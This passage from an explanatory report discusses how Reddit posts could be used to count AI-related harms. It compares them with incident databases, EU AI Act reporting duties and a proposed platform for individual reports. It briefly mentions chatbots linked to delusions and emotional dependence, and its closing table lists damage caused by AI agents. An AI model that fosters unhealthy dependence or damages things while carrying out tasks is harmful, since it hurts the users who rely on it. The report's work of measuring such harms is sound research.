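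Incident databases collect known cases. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to find incidents in international news and lists over 17,000, according to Rowe and colleagues. The AI Incident Database accepts contributions based on news, industry and academic sources and lists over 1,600. The tenfold difference shows how much the total depends on how cases are collected.

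These databases are a poor check on trends in Reddit posts because publicity affects both. If newspapers write more about chatbots and delusions, the databases gain entries and more Reddit users may describe their own experiences, so both counts could rise even if no more people were harmed. The databases are more useful for dating the first publicly known case of a new harm, to see whether Reddit users had described it earlier.

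Incident reports that companies must file by law could depend less on news coverage. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates two reporting duties. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems must report them to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The first duty took effect in August 2025. The second depends on the rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed postponing those rules in November 2025, so this duty may not be producing reports yet.

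Even when both duties are in force, they will provide little information about emotional dependence. A serious incident means an event such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not companion chatbots. Companies can also report only the cases they learn about. The Act doesn't require authorities to publish individual reports, so outside researchers may have nothing to compare with Reddit posts.

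### No test on future data

No published study appears to have fixed a method for counting AI harms on Reddit and then tested it against an outside measure as new figures arrived. The agreement with donated conversations was found in old data. Rowe and colleagues did not examine whether users' anxieties are reliable early signals of real harm, but they say future work could.

A first test could use existing data to check whether Reddit posts improve forecasts of ChatGPT use. Before each new release of OpenAI's usage series, researchers would publish two forecasts of the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection. One would use only past figures, and the other would also use posts from r/ChatGPT, which PuLSE already processes every day. If the second forecast was no better after a few years, posts would add little information even about use, let alone harm. OpenAI might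 have to provide more detailed figures, because its files group the 23 detailed labels into seven broad topics.

Testing early detection requires a different design, similar to the one WEB-RADR used for drug side effects. Researchers would record every alert from a Reddit system for two years. Investigators who didn't know which suspected harms had triggered an alert would then decide which ones were real. The system would be useful if it flagged the real harms more often than the others, and sooner than journalists or the companies did.

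### Asking people to report harms

Dai and colleagues suggest another source, a platform built to collect people's experiences of AI products. Two of them, Dai and Recht, had developed the idea with other colleagues in 2025 and called it "aggregated individual reporting". People report problems to a shared database, and researchers look for patterns across the reports, such as a group of users affected more than others. National systems for reporting drug side effects work in much the same way.

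A form can collect facts that a Reddit post often leaves out, such as the product, the person's age and the date the problem began. Fixed questions reduce the effect of changing slang, and investigators can contact people who agree to be contacted. But a form can list only the harms its designers thought of, so it needs a space for people to describe other harms.

Reporting bias remains because people have to know that the platform exists, and those who do may be unusually well informed or unusually angry. Television coverage could multiply the reports, as it did for the antidepressant in New Zealand. The form could help detect this by asking what prompted the person to write. If reports rise from 400 to 1,000 a month, and 600 people say they saw a television programme and that their problem began long before it, the rise is mostly due to publicity.

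The form could also ask whether the person had posted about the problem on Reddit. If 5% said yes, researchers could use that as a rough posting rate and estimate from 500 posts that 10,000 people were harmed. That estimate would probably be too low, because people who fill in forms are probably also more willing than average to post. If the true rate were 1%, 500 posts would mean 50,000 people were harmed.

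### Which counts could be recalibrated now

Recalibrating a Reddit count requires a reference measure that is updated repeatedly, but OpenAI has published its estimate of emotional attachment only once. Researchers could use that estimate to calibrate a Reddit count for October 2025, but they could not tell whether the relation between the two had changed by spring 2026. This table shows what researchers can do with the existing measures.

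| Problem | Outside measure | What a Reddit count can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Service outages | Companies' own records of downtime | Be recalibrated, though the records are usually enough |
| Personal use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's monthly usage series | Perhaps be recalibrated, but only to use |
| Emotional dependence | One estimate from October 2025 | Suggest a trend that researchers then investigate |
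| Psychosis or suicidal crisis | One estimate from October 2025, and scattered clinical cases | Prompt an investigation |
| Grief after a company withdraws a model | No regular measure, but a known date | Show when to survey the affected users |
| Damage by AI agents | No regular measure, but logs of individual cases | Prompt an engineer to check the logs |

Reddit counts of emotional dependence could be ready for recalibration fairly soon. OpenAI already has software to detect such dependence and could publish its October 2025 measure every month, with error rates from a fresh sample labelled by clinicians. Whenever it changed the software, it would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. An outside auditor could check the samples without releasing anyone's messages. Other companies would have to do the same, because a user who moved from ChatGPT to a companion app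 would otherwise appear to have recovered.
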